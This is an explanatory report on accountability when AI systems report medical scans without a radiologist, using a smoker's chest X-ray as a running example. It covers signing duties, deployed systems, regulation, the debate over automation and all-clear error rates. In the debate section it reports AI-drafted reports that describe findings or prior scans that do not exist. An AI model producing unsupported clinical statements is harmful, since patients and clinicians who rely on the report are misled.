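# Accountability when automation replaces the professional behind a judgement, with medical scan reporting as the example

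## What does a qualified person do by signing a scan report?

A scan report is a written interpretation of a medical image, such as an X-ray, an MRI scan or a CT scan (which assembles cross-sections of the body from many X-rays). The reporter is the qualified person who interprets the scan and signs the report, usually a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in imaging). Reporters increasingly work with software that marks or scores scans or drafts reports. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that 69% of UK radiology departments were using AI tools by the College's 2024 census. Most of this use is decision support, in which the reporter still reads the scan and signs the report. In autonomous reporting, a system issues the final result and no qualified person reads the images. The all-clear, a result stating that the scan shows nothing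 abnormal, is the obvious candidate for autonomous reporting because normal scans take up much of reporters' time.

Suppose that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss has a chest X-ray, and some days later receives the message "the system found nothing". The clinical details come from *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), which notes that such a patient may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. The message could therefore be accurate about the X-ray and still leave the smoker without a scan they need. No UK hospital could lawfully send it today, because the law requires a human to sign the report.

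### From request to result

The Royal College of Radiologists' *The diagnostic radiology life cycle* (2025) divides the work into what happens before, during and after imaging. For X-rays and CT, which expose the patient to radiation, the UK's Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, or IR(ME)R, also assign duties to particular people. The College's guide *IR(ME)R* (2026), written with four partner bodies, explains the four roles. The employer runs the service, the referrer asks for the scan, and the practitioner decides whether the benefit to the patient outweighs the radiation risk. The operator carries out the practical tasks, and several operators may share one examination.

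The smoker's general practitioner would be the referrer. The request has to contain enough medical history for someone else to judge it, so the form should include the cough, the weight loss and the smoking, along with the question the doctor wants answered. A practitioner then justifies the exposure, or an operator authorises it under guidelines issued by a named practitioner. A radiographer confirms the patient's identity, takes the image and checks that it is good enough to use. If the image shows something alarming, the radiographer can alert a clinician straight away.

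The images then go to an archive, where software may analyse them first and attach its result for the reporter to consider. The reporter opens the images next to the patient's earlier scans and reports, interprets them, usually dictates the text, and signs. In law this interpretation is a "clinical evaluation", which is an operator's task. The employer must make sure that somebody records one, including the outcome and its implications, for every patient exposed. The College and its partners treat an exposure without an evaluation as unjustified because the patient has received radiation without any benefit.

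The finished report goes back to the referrer. NHS England's *Guidance on patient digital notification of diagnostic imaging reports* makes the referrer responsible for reviewing the result, acting on it and telling the patient. It also recommends releasing reports to patients automatically four weeks after verification, in case nobody has contacted them. So the smoker would normally hear the result from the general practitioner, and might never learn who read the X-ray.

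The person who reports a scan is not always a radiologist. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) allow for trained radiographers who report within teams led by consultant radiologists, and for orthopaedic surgeons who interpret their own patients' X-rays and write the interpretation in the notes. An intensive care doctor may do the same to check that a tube is in the right place. If a machine replaced the reporter, the smoker would lose a trained person with authority to make this judgement, though not necessarily a specialist doctor.

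Signing a scan report does not by itself get the report read, and the process can still fail when qualified people handle every step. HSSIB, which investigates safety failures in England's health service, examined the case of a 76-year-old woman who went to an emergency department with chest pain and whose chest X-ray showed lung cancer. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Alerts and notification of imaging reports* says that several clinical teams failed to report the finding and act on it promptly, that her diagnosis was delayed, and that the case is "by no means isolated". The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Unlocking Solutions in Imaging* describes similar failures where one team hands care to another without a clear local policy.

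### Six functions of the reporter

The reporter's part in this chain looks like a single act, but it bundles together several functions that could in principle come apart:

1. Reading the image.
2. Relating the image to the clinical question.
3. Adopting the judgement by name.
4. Being reachable for questions.
5. Correcting errors and disclosing them.
6. Being open to discipline and to suit.

As well as looking for the suspected disease, the reporter has to judge whether the image is good enough to support a diagnosis and, if it isn't, add a caveat or ask for a repeat. The Royal College of Radiologists also expects somebody to review everything in the images, including areas the request didn't ask about. The smoker's doctor is worried about the lungs, but the review should also cover abnormalities elsewhere, such as in a rib.

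The reporter then turns to the clinical question, which may justify further tests even if the image is normal. The British Institute of Radiology's *Clinical Evaluation* (2025) defines evaluation as assessing images in the context of the patient's history and examination. Under the College's reporting standards, the report's conclusion should answer the referrer's direct and implied questions and, where relevant, state how well the test detects the suspected disease. If the scan leaves a necessary question unanswered, the reporter should recommend a specific next step and avoid stock phrases such as "clinical correlation advised". A good report on the smoker might therefore record no abnormality on the X-ray, add that a normal X-ray does not rule out lung cancer, and recommend a CT scan because of the weight loss.

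The general practitioner already knows about the weight loss and can order the CT scan without prompting, so an all-clear from a machine would not remove clinical judgement from the smoker's care altogether. But it would remove the second person to think about the problem, the one who knows best what a chest X-ray can miss. Nash and colleagues note that AI-generated reports may not take the request and the clinical information into account, though a developer could design the software to use the request form along with the image. Human reporters are therefore not the only ones who could use this information, and they depend on the referrer to supply it. The College warns that an interpretation may be wrong if the details on the request are missing or misleading.

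In the profession, signing off a report means that a named professional adopts it as their own judgement. The Royal College of Radiologists' standards say a report should state the author's name, job title or professional status, registration body and registration number, and name everyone else who contributed. The author should be on the register of a UK regulator, in good standing, and working within a defined scope of practice. Radiation guidance from the College and its partners says a signature "indicates the duty holder is taking responsibility for that specific task", and that nobody should sign for something outside their competence. A duty holder may hand the task to a competent colleague but remains responsible for it, and must oversee or check the work and sign for it. Most signatures are now electronic, so they rely on personal passwords and timestamped entries. In the United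 States, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2020) similarly require the radiologist or other practitioner to sign hospital reports of their own interpretations.

Under the same standards, the report should identify AI-generated content. A named human author should review, verify and approve every contribution from AI, and is responsible for the final report. The standards also forbid using structured or AI-generated formats "to imply a degree of scrutiny that has not taken place". A list of normal organs suggests that somebody looked at each one. If nobody did, the report misleads its reader even when every line is correct. On this view, a person who signs is partly stating that they looked at the scan and reached the report's conclusion, so adding a name to a finished text is not enough.

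Signing a report makes the reporter reachable mainly to the referring clinician. The General Medical Council's *Annex* of extracts from *Good medical practice*, the code for UK doctors, obliges a doctor to give their registered name or reference number to any patient who asks. But the College's standards keep personal contact details off the report, and patients who open it online should see a standard sentence directing their questions to the clinician who referred them. The referrer can ring the reporter, but the smoker usually cannot. In an account on the American College of Radiology's website, a patient describes being told by a doctor, after a CT scan in an emergency department, that some unexpected findings needed a biopsy. The doctor explained the situation and the next steps, but the patient had "no idea" whether a human or an algorithm had reached that conclusion. The signature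 ensures that somebody can give the reasons for the conclusion, even when a different doctor explains the result to the patient.

The College encourages hospitals to hold back a new report for up to two minutes so that the reporter can fix typing errors. Once anyone else has opened the report, every change needs a documented new version and a notice to the people who rely on the report. A reporter who has second thoughts, or a colleague who offers a second opinion, can instead attach an addendum, which leaves the original text unchanged.

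Disclosure is harder. Doctors have a professional duty of candour, which requires them to be open with patients when something has gone wrong. In the General Medical Council's example *Radiologist error*, a doctor wonders whether there is any point in telling a patient about a mistake when the news can no longer change the outcome. The Council says that withholding the information would not be acceptable, particularly if the mistake delayed the patient's treatment. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Professional duty of candour* (2022) has a section on why this can be difficult in radiology. The College also asks hospitals to tell patients before a scan that imaging can miss things, which shifts some of the duty from the reporter to the hospital.

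Finally, signing exposes the professional to regulatory and legal consequences. The registration number links them to a regulator that can restrict or end their practice, and the name identifies them as a possible defendant. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, reports that its most expensive radiology case over a reporting error between 2016 and mid-2023 came to more than £400,000, including damages and legal costs. This maximum is not a guide to the typical claim. The professional remains exposed when using software. In *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, the General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take with AI, while developers and employers remain responsible for their parts in creating, testing and updating it. *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, from MDDUS, another medical defence body, places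 accountability on the clinician whose name is on the record.

The quality of the judgement depends on how well the image is read and related to the question. The other functions concern what happens to the judgement afterwards, and would matter even if machines read X-rays better than any radiologist.

### Answering for one result and answering for a service

The later functions on the list involve two duties, answerability and liability. Answerability is the duty to explain a judgement to those it affects and to respond when it is challenged. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. They often fall on the same person, but either can exist without the other. A hospital might pay the smoker's family a settlement without anybody explaining why the X-ray led to no further test. A radiologist who made an honest and reasonable mistake might explain it in full and owe no compensation.

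An accountability gap exists when a judgement causes harm and no person or body is clearly obliged to explain, correct or compensate. If an AI system gives the smoker the all-clear on its own and the smoker turns out to have had lung cancer all along, existing rules do not settle who has those duties. Nash and colleagues find no established framework of accountability for errors made by AI, and the Royal College of Radiologists describes the case law as limited. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that when a national commission on healthcare AI asked for evidence in the UK, between 77% and 88% of each group of respondents judged the legal framework insufficient or significantly incomplete. The medicines regulator has since accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, but this does not immediately change the law, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will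 Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026).

Some responsibility remains even without a reporter, because UK radiation law separates responsibility for a service from responsibility for a single result. The employer is responsible for the service's written procedures, training, equipment and audit. In an NHS hospital, the chief executive generally represents the employer. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* states that the employer cannot delegate these legal duties. The operator is responsible for the particular task, which for a reporter means the individual patient's evaluation. AI adds another role on the service side, since the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* advises hospitals to make a designated person responsible for checking how a tool performs once it is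 in use.

With autonomous reporting, everyone on the service side could stay in place. They could tell the smoker why the hospital chose the system, how it performed in testing and how often it is known to miss a cancer. If the smoker asked why a cough and weight loss had not led to a CT scan, they could describe how the system works but could not give anyone's reasons, because no person had considered the question when the scan was reported. The general practitioner might have considered it later, but only after receiving a result that indicated no need for further investigation.

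## Where do machines already report scans with no radiologist?

Some health services already act on X-rays that no radiologist has read. They include tuberculosis screening programmes in places with few or no radiologists, and at least one Lithuanian clinic that X-rays people who need a health check for work. Several hospitals have software approved for autonomous reporting, but a radiologist still reads each scan and signs the report, either because national law requires it or because the hospital is still testing the software.

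### From marking a region to issuing the report

Software has entered scan reporting in steps. Vara, a Berlin company that makes breast screening software, dates the first step to the early 2000s, when companies began selling tools that mark a region of the image for the radiologist to look at. These tools did not rate how suspicious a region was, and they marked far too many harmless ones. About ten years ago, most companies moved to software that also scores a finding by level of suspicion or category. The radiologist still reads the whole scan and can ignore the score.

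Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois, put a generative AI model into everyday use drafting X-ray reports. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* compared radiologists' work on these drafts with their most recent reports written without AI. Documentation became 15.5% more efficient on average, according to Physics World. The radiologist corrects and signs each draft, so the report is still a human judgement, at least formally.

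Only the last step, autonomous reporting, removes the reporter. At every earlier step, a wrong mark, score or draft reaches the patient only if a reporter lets it through. Autonomous reporting is also a narrower task than drafting. A drafting model has to describe whatever the image shows, while the autonomous systems now on sale for chest X-rays and mammograms only have to identify scans that are clearly normal and pass the rest to a person.

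Most newly purchased tools are less autonomous. Queen Victoria Hospital (2026), an NHS hospital, introduced a tool in August that can identify up to 124 findings on a chest X-ray and helps staff decide which X-rays to report first. The hospital describes it as decision support, and a clinician still reports the X-rays.

### Approved systems and their actual use

IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018 for primary care clinics, with no clinician interpreting the result. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* calls it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The system looks for a single disease and replaces an eye doctor. The authorisation allows clinics to use the system but doesn't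 show how many do.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, brought autonomous reporting to radiology. It received its CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, in March 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. ChestLink is certified as Class IIb, the EU's second-highest risk class for medical devices. The software issues a final report only when it rates a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence.

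Oxipit limits ChestLink to X-rays that any radiologist would call normal, and gives two reasons. Radiologists often disagree about subtle findings, and they also know something of the patient's history, while the software has only the image. The limit deals with the disagreements, but the software still lacks the patient's history, so the limit would not help the smoker.

Oxipit says on its product page that hospitals should introduce ChestLink in three stages. The software first runs on the hospital's old X-rays, perhaps two years' worth, to show what share it could handle, and the company examines possible misses case by case. In the second stage, it runs in the background on new X-rays while radiologists report all of them as usual, and staff from the hospital and the company review any mismatches. It issues final reports only in the third stage, with regular audits. A hospital can stay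 at the second stage for as long as it likes, so a contract for ChestLink doesn't prove that the software is reporting autonomously there.

The best evidence that anyone has reached the third stage comes from Šeškinės Poliklinika, a public clinic in Vilnius that takes more than 2,700 chest X-rays a month. Its head of radiology, Antanas Pempe, describes the arrangement in Oxipit's *Embracing AI for efficient chest X-ray reporting and quality assurance*. The clinic uses ChestLink for occupational health checks, which people need for a job or a licence. Most of the people checked are healthy. The software clears about 80% of these X-rays, so the examining doctor can proceed without waiting for a radiologist. A shorter Oxipit notice gives the figure as up to 80% of "routine, healthy chest X-rays", which readers could mistake for a share of the clinic's whole workload.

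According to the same case study, reimbursement rules still require radiologists to sign off on all reports, so a radiologist's name seems to end up on results that another doctor has already acted on. It isn't clear whether the radiologist opens the image before signing. A radiologist who does is providing a late check on a fast provisional result, but one who doesn't is signing for a reading that nobody did.

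Kaunas City Polyclinic, which takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year, also uses ChestLink for preventive checks on employees, drivers and people going to work abroad. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* says that healthy patients can go home quickly after the exam. The information about both clinics comes from the company that sells the software, and nobody has published an independent count of patients whose X-rays were not read by a radiologist.

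Hospitals that treat sick people have held back from autonomous reporting. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has worked with Oxipit since 2018 and tested ChestLink on about 20,000 chest X-rays, but has not moved to autonomous reporting. Roughly half of the hospital's chest X-rays are normal, but the software's confidence was high enough to clear only 15–20% of the total. The difference from the 80% in Vilnius is probably due more to the patients than to the software. Vestre Viken, a Norwegian hospital trust, began a pilot in 2025 in which ChestLink writes preliminary reports for radiologists. Its implementation leader told Oxipit (2025) that use without a radiologist's review is a "future goal". Other customers have bought Oxipit's products for sorting the queue, second readings or pre-filled reports.

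In September 2026 Vara received the first CE certificate for software that reports screening mammograms as normal with no radiologist reading them. Europe's breast screening programmes have every mammogram read twice, although about 97% are normal. Under the certificate, the software alone can report the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The Next Web notes that the certificate covers only organised screening. It does not cover a woman who has found a lump. This removes much of the smoker's problem, because a woman invited to routine screening usually has no complaint that a normal image would leave unexplained.

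No screening programme is known to be using this mode yet, and Vara does not expect any to adopt it immediately. The company says that more than half of Germany's organised screening programme runs on its software, but radiologists there read the mammograms with the software's help. PRAIM, the large German study that Vara cites in support of its product, also tested assisted reading, so it supports leaving the radiologist out only indirectly. Radiologists in the study chose when to use the software, and used it for 260,739 of the 463,094 women. Vara attributes the certificate largely to its monitoring system, which returns a clinic to full radiologist reading if performance moves outside set limits.

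### Tuberculosis screening

Tuberculosis programmes have gone further than any hospital, chiefly because many of them had nobody to report scans in the first place. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays for people aged 15 and over in populations that should have tuberculosis screening. WHO (2021) made the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO (2025) repeats it in newer guidelines.

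WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that many places lack trained readers, and that the readers they have often disagree. The expert group compared three products with human readers and found little difference in accuracy. It added that the comparison might overstate human accuracy, since in many clinics a general practitioner with no radiology training reads the X-rays. In June 2025 WHO approved six products after an independent evaluation, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). The recommendation still does not cover children under 15.

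The software gives each X-ray a score for how likely tuberculosis is. The screening programme chooses a threshold, and people who score above it go on to a laboratory test, usually of their sputum. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, stresses that the score is not a diagnosis and should be used alongside laboratory confirmation. The laboratory test catches false alarms among people with high scores, but someone with a low score may get neither a test nor a human reader, in which case the software's result is final.

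The WHO group listed the software's inability to detect lung diseases other than tuberculosis as a drawback. If the smoker went through such a programme, a low score would give no information about whether they had cancer.

A project in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, shows how people set the threshold in practice. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, added the software to its screening there in late 2022. Min (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, reports that staff started with a threshold of 25 because it would refer the same share of people for testing (35%) as the on-site radiologists had. Referrals rose to 37.5% within two weeks, so staff raised the threshold to 28. About eight months later, after reviewing the results and hearing from the people running the programme, they raised it to 32, which meant that someone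 who scored 30 would have had a sputum test in the spring of 2023 but not that autumn.

For both changes, staff considered how many tests the project could handle and how many cases it was finding. Over the year the project screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases. Staff used their judgement to set a cut-off score for the whole district, but nobody had to make a separate judgement about the person who scored 30.

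The alternative in such places is often no X-ray reading. Min, Halton and colleagues (2025), in *Scanned*, report that more than 60% of the people with confirmed tuberculosis in Tondo had no symptoms, so a programme that only asked about symptoms would have missed them. They also report that the software struggles to tell whether an image is good enough to use, which is part of the job of reporting a scan, and that a poor image can produce an unreliable score. In some countries they have seen systems left unused or running with the wrong settings because nobody had supplied instructions or follow-up support.

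It is hard to say how common this kind of screening is. Macpherson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Policies, practices, opportunities and challenges for tuberculosis screening*, surveyed national programmes between December 2021 and March 2022. Of 42 countries that screened with chest X-rays, 14 used the software at all and only four used it for most of their screening. Use has probably grown since. Sands (2026), in *A New Front Line*, reports that AI reads X-rays in more than 22 of the countries where the Global Fund, which finances tuberculosis programmes, invests. In July, the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI, 2026) announced agreements that cut the annual price of two products by up to 65%. These figures do not show how often a doctor or nurse also looks at the image. In Tondo, at least, physicians used the software while interpreting X-rays themselves.

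### Who may let a machine report?

In the EU, a manufacturer can sell a device once an independent assessment organisation, called a notified body, has certified it, but national rules still determine who must sign a report. According to Leiden's account, Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act both require a physician to validate a result before it goes out. The Next Web, however, reports that the Act's duty of human oversight will apply to medical devices only from 2 August 2028, so until then the requirement would come from Dutch law alone. Vara also interprets that duty differently, saying that continuous oversight of the whole system can satisfy it without a check on every scan. Breast-screening programmes may use the autonomous mode only if national guidelines allow it.

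In the UK, the radiation regulations known as IR(ME)R require a human signature, which prevents machines from reporting alone. The regulations do not cover MRI or ultrasound, but the Royal College of Radiologists' reporting standards still call for a named human author. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies, regulators, companies and patients to agree what safety standard would justify amending the regulations. They also point to data protection law, which lets people opt out of decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them. A hospital would need a way to find a human reporter for anyone who opted out.

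The US has no general ban on autonomous devices, as the authorisation of IDx-DR shows, but the radiology profession has resisted them. In 2020, after an FDA workshop, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) jointly wrote that autonomous AI was not ready for clinical use. The Verge Today reports that they objected to inconsistent results and to weaker performance on patients unlike those in the original test settings. FDA clearance alone would not decide whether a device could report scans without a radiologist, because states have their own rules on who may read them. For mammograms, regulations under the federal Mammography Quality Standards Act also require the report to name the physician who interpreted the images.

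In 2026 the Ghana Association of Radiologists warned diagnostic centres against issuing AI-generated reports without a licensed doctor's authorisation. It told any centre relying on such reports to stop immediately or risk legal and regulatory consequences, and urged the authorities to strengthen enforcement. The wording suggests that the association believes some centres already do this, although News Ghana names none and gives no numbers. If the association is right, some autonomous reporting is done with software that nobody approved for the purpose, in places where a centre can buy a program more easily than it can hire a radiologist.

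### The case for going further

In the UK, the argument for letting machines report scans starts with the backlog. Nash and colleagues put the shortage of radiologists at 30%, rising to 40% by 2028, and estimate that 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Chest X-rays make up about 40% of all diagnostic imaging. Even a cancer that any radiologist would spot goes undetected while the X-ray is unread, so a machine that cleared the normal X-rays could get the abnormal ones read sooner. This benefit must be weighed against whatever the machine misses.

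The benefit depends on where the software is used. Leiden takes 80 to 100 chest X-rays a day, and each takes a doctor three to four minutes to read. If ChestLink cleared 15–20% of them, and these took as long to read as the rest, the hospital would save between about 35 and 80 minutes a day. That would help on a night shift, when junior doctors do much of the reading, but it would not end a national shortage. A clinic that X-rays mostly healthy job applicants could benefit much more.

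Hospital managers have also noticed the cost. Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the US. At a forum on 25 March 2026 he said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", if hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. AI would read mammograms and X-rays first and radiologists would check whatever it marked as abnormal, which is close to the division of labour in Vara's certificate. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that Katz asked the other chief executives why they shouldn't push to change New York State's rules. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, said the change would be "a game-changer".

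Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only readings "would immediately result in patient harm and death" and that hospitals would accept harm to patients to cut costs if the law allowed it. His prediction is too sweeping for the little evidence available. The Lithuanian clinics report no such harm, though their patients are mostly healthy and this information comes through the seller. His suspicion about motives has some basis, since Katz spoke of "major savings", but radiologists have an interest in the outcome too.

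The dispute was argued more carefully at the RSNA's annual meeting in December 2025. Saurabh Jha, a chest radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued for full automation of chest X-rays, with radiologists moving to quality control. He considers the chest X-ray no longer a diagnostic test but a routine measurement, like a white blood cell count, which pathologists don't recheck by hand each time. According to Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Jha thinks a report on a portable chest X-ray needs to cover where the tubes and lines are, whether the lungs hold more or less air than before, and whether air has leaked into the space around a lung.

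The comparison with a blood count works for a patient in intensive care who has an X-ray to confirm that a tube is in place, because the doctors already know what is wrong and want only that one fact. It works poorly for the smoker, whose doctor ordered the X-ray to find out what is wrong, because a blood count does not normally come with a recommendation about which test to do next.

Jha had another argument that is harder to answer. If a radiologist must check every X-ray, he asked, what is the point of the AI? Experience in Norway gives him some support. Vestre Viken introduced software that helps radiographers find broken bones, and patients without fractures now go home sooner. But *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow*, from the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research, found that radiologists had gained no time after five years. Northwestern's drafts did save radiologists time, but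 a saving of about 15% is small next to a shortage of 30%.

Warren Gefter, an emeritus radiologist at the same university, called totally autonomous reading "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future", as Klenske reported in the meeting's daily bulletin. He gave examples of AI reports that mentioned a hip replacement on a chest X-ray, or compared the image with earlier scans that did not exist. He also said that no method yet reliably detects in real time when a system's performance is slipping. He preferred to have AI draft reports and gather a patient's earlier scans and records, with a radiologist in charge.

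Gefter's examples come from models that write free text. So does the estimate by Eun Kyoung Hong of Stanford, who judged the debate, that 15–20% of generated reports contain unsupported statements. This evidence counts heavily against Jha's plan to automate every chest X-ray, but less against software that only separates normal X-rays from the rest. Gefter accepted this, telling the meeting that AI does well at identifying normal chest X-rays and at tuberculosis screening in poor regions, and that it was already being used autonomously for both. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about abnormal scans. In an informal poll afterwards, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*. Hong objected on grounds of responsibility as well as accuracy, saying that AI can help to write reports but "it's just not ready to sign them".

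Even if machines reported only the normal scans, radiologists' remaining work would change. A radiologist at the Vilnius clinic said that healthy chest X-rays have "no educational value", but Nash and colleagues regard confidently calling a scan normal as a critical skill, sometimes harder than spotting disease. They also worry that seeing only abnormal scans would gradually shift radiologists' sense of what normal looks like. They suggest leaving a random selection of normal X-rays in every radiologist's list and having trainees report a share of those the machine has already cleared.

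## How much does a machine's "nothing found" tell the patient?

A machine reports "nothing found" when a scan's score falls below a cut-off that somebody chose in advance. How far a patient can rely on that result depends on both the software and factors outside it, above all the share of the clinic's patients who are ill.

### From score to all-clear

The breast screening software in PRAIM, the large German study, gives each examination a score between 0 (nothing suspicious) and 1 (as suspicious as possible). It combines scores for the individual images, including the woman's earlier mammograms if she has any (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Chest X-rays are harder to sum up in one number because they can show so many different problems. According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule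 Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, for a Danish study in 2024 a vendor put its tool's separate scores for 85 findings on a common scale and used the highest as the score for the whole X-ray. A single strongly suspected finding was therefore enough to prevent an all-clear.

A scan that scores below the threshold gets an all-clear, and the rest go to a radiologist. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal scans that a reader or system classifies as abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal scans that it classifies as normal. Raising the threshold clears more normal scans, which increases specificity, but it also clears more abnormal ones, which reduces sensitivity. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed abnormalities and more normal scans for radiologists to read.

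Louis Plesner, a radiology researcher in Copenhagen, and his colleagues measured this trade-off in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). They used chest X-rays from 1,961 adults at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists labelled 1,231 of the X-rays "remarkable", meaning they showed more than predefined harmless findings, and 730 "unremarkable". With the threshold set to catch 99.9% of the remarkable X-rays, the software correctly cleared 179 of the 730 unremarkable ones. At 99.0% it cleared 344, and at 98.0% it cleared 385.

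Relaxing the threshold from 99.9% to 99.0% cleared 165 more harmless X-rays and missed about 11 more remarkable ones. Relaxing it further to 98.0% cleared only 41 more harmless X-rays and missed about 12 more remarkable ones. One X-ray that the software flagged at 99.0% but missed at 98.0% was of a 67-year-old woman whose tumour looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist who originally reported the X-ray had referred her for a CT scan, but she would have received an all-clear at the 98.0% setting if no person had reported the X-ray.

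People sometimes choose a threshold by the share of examinations it will mark as normal, rather than by the number of missed cancers they would accept. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to use the software, describes a simulation in which researchers picked a score in advance that would exclude about half of all examinations from reading. The developers of the PRAIM software calibrated it to mark an average of 60% of examinations as normal. Choosing a threshold this way fixes how much work radiologists save, and the number of missed cancers then depends on that choice.

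A threshold that works in one place may also be wrong in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography software in the NHS. The researchers first ran it on 115,973 stored mammograms, then on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the stored ones that the threshold needed recalibrating.

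### How often is the all-clear wrong?

In an earlier study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested ChestLink, the Lithuanian software certified for autonomous reporting. They ran it on chest X-rays of 1,529 adults, taken at four hospitals in and around Copenhagen in January 2020. Three chest radiologists decided which X-rays were abnormal. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, a sensitivity of 99.1%. The hospitals' original reports mentioned an abnormality in 779 of 1,078, or 72.3% (the researchers left out 22 patients whose reports were inadequate). ChestLink cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, a specificity of 28%. Those 120 made up 7.8% of the whole set, and radiologists would still have had to read every X-ray it didn't clear.

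A patient given an all-clear needs to know what share of all-clears are wrong. The percentages above don't directly measure this. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays that the software catches.

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 300 are abnormal. With a sensitivity of 99.1%, the software wrongly clears about 3 of the 300. With a specificity of 28%, it correctly clears 196 of the 700 normal ones. Of the roughly 199 all-clears, about 1 in 74 is wrong. Plesner and colleagues found only ten misses, so their sensitivity figure is uncertain, with a range of 98.3% to 99.6%. At the bottom of that range, about 1 in 40 all-clears would be wrong, and at the top about 1 in 165.

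The Danish patients were sicker than those in this example, with 72% of their X-rays abnormal. ChestLink cleared 130 of the X-rays and was wrong about 10, or 1 in 13.

The same calculation gives a far worse result for radiologists. Their reports had a specificity of 91.8%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. In the example of 1,000 X-rays, they would correctly clear about 643 of the normal ones and wrongly clear 83 of the abnormal ones, so about 1 all-clear in 9 would be wrong. Among the actual Danish patients, more than two in five of the radiologists' all-clears were wrong.

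Most of these errors, however, would not have mattered to the patient. Plesner's group counted any departure from a perfect chest as abnormal, including an extra rib at the base of the neck or slight wear in the spine. Of the 299 abnormal X-rays reported as normal, 190 had only minor findings like these. The hospitals did not routinely report them, so a radiologist who noticed a worn spine and rightly left it out was recorded as having missed it. The group accepted that they had probably underestimated the reports' sensitivity as a result.

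Nine of ChestLink's ten misses were just as minor. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023) describes the tenth, a faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain and shortness of breath. A CT scan revealed it five hours later. The radiologist had also reported his X-ray as normal. ChestLink missed 1 of 617 critical findings, and the radiologists' reports missed 39 of 597. Among all-clears, 1 in 130 from the software and about 1 in 18 from the reports missed a critical finding, but the software's rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single miss.

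The comparison also favours the software because ChestLink issued all-clears only for the easiest X-rays, while the radiologists had to reach a conclusion about every patient. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Plesner's group called a direct comparison of accuracy "not meaningful" and thought that a radiologist could probably match the software by flagging everything doubtful. Software can work like that only because a radiologist reads whatever it flags. Nobody would want a radiologist to do the same, since 309 of the 429 patients with normal X-rays would have been told otherwise or sent for more tests.

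Patients sent by general practitioners are usually healthier than those in hospital. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024) examined 522 chest X-rays that general practices and outpatient clinics had requested from Frimley Health, an NHS trust. They found that 88% were normal. The table below repeats the calculation for such a group, assuming the software and the radiologists perform as they did in Denmark. It counts every abnormality, however minor.

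| Patients | X-rays that are abnormal | Software's all-clears per 1,000 X-rays | Share wrong | Radiologists' all-clears per 1,000 X-rays | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General practice and outpatients (Frimley) | 12% | 247 | 1 in 220 | 839 | 1 in 25 |
| Worked example | 30% | 199 | 1 in 74 | 726 | 1 in 9 |
| Hospital patients (Denmark) | 72% | 85 | 1 in 13 | 457 | 1 in 2.3 |

The software is equally good in all three rows, but its all-clear is about 17 times as likely to be wrong in the last row as in the first. A seller could therefore make an all-clear look very reliable by testing the software on healthy people. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, gives an example from an emergency department. Four of 346 chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. The software found only three of the four,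 yet 99.7% of its negative results were correct because almost nobody had the condition.

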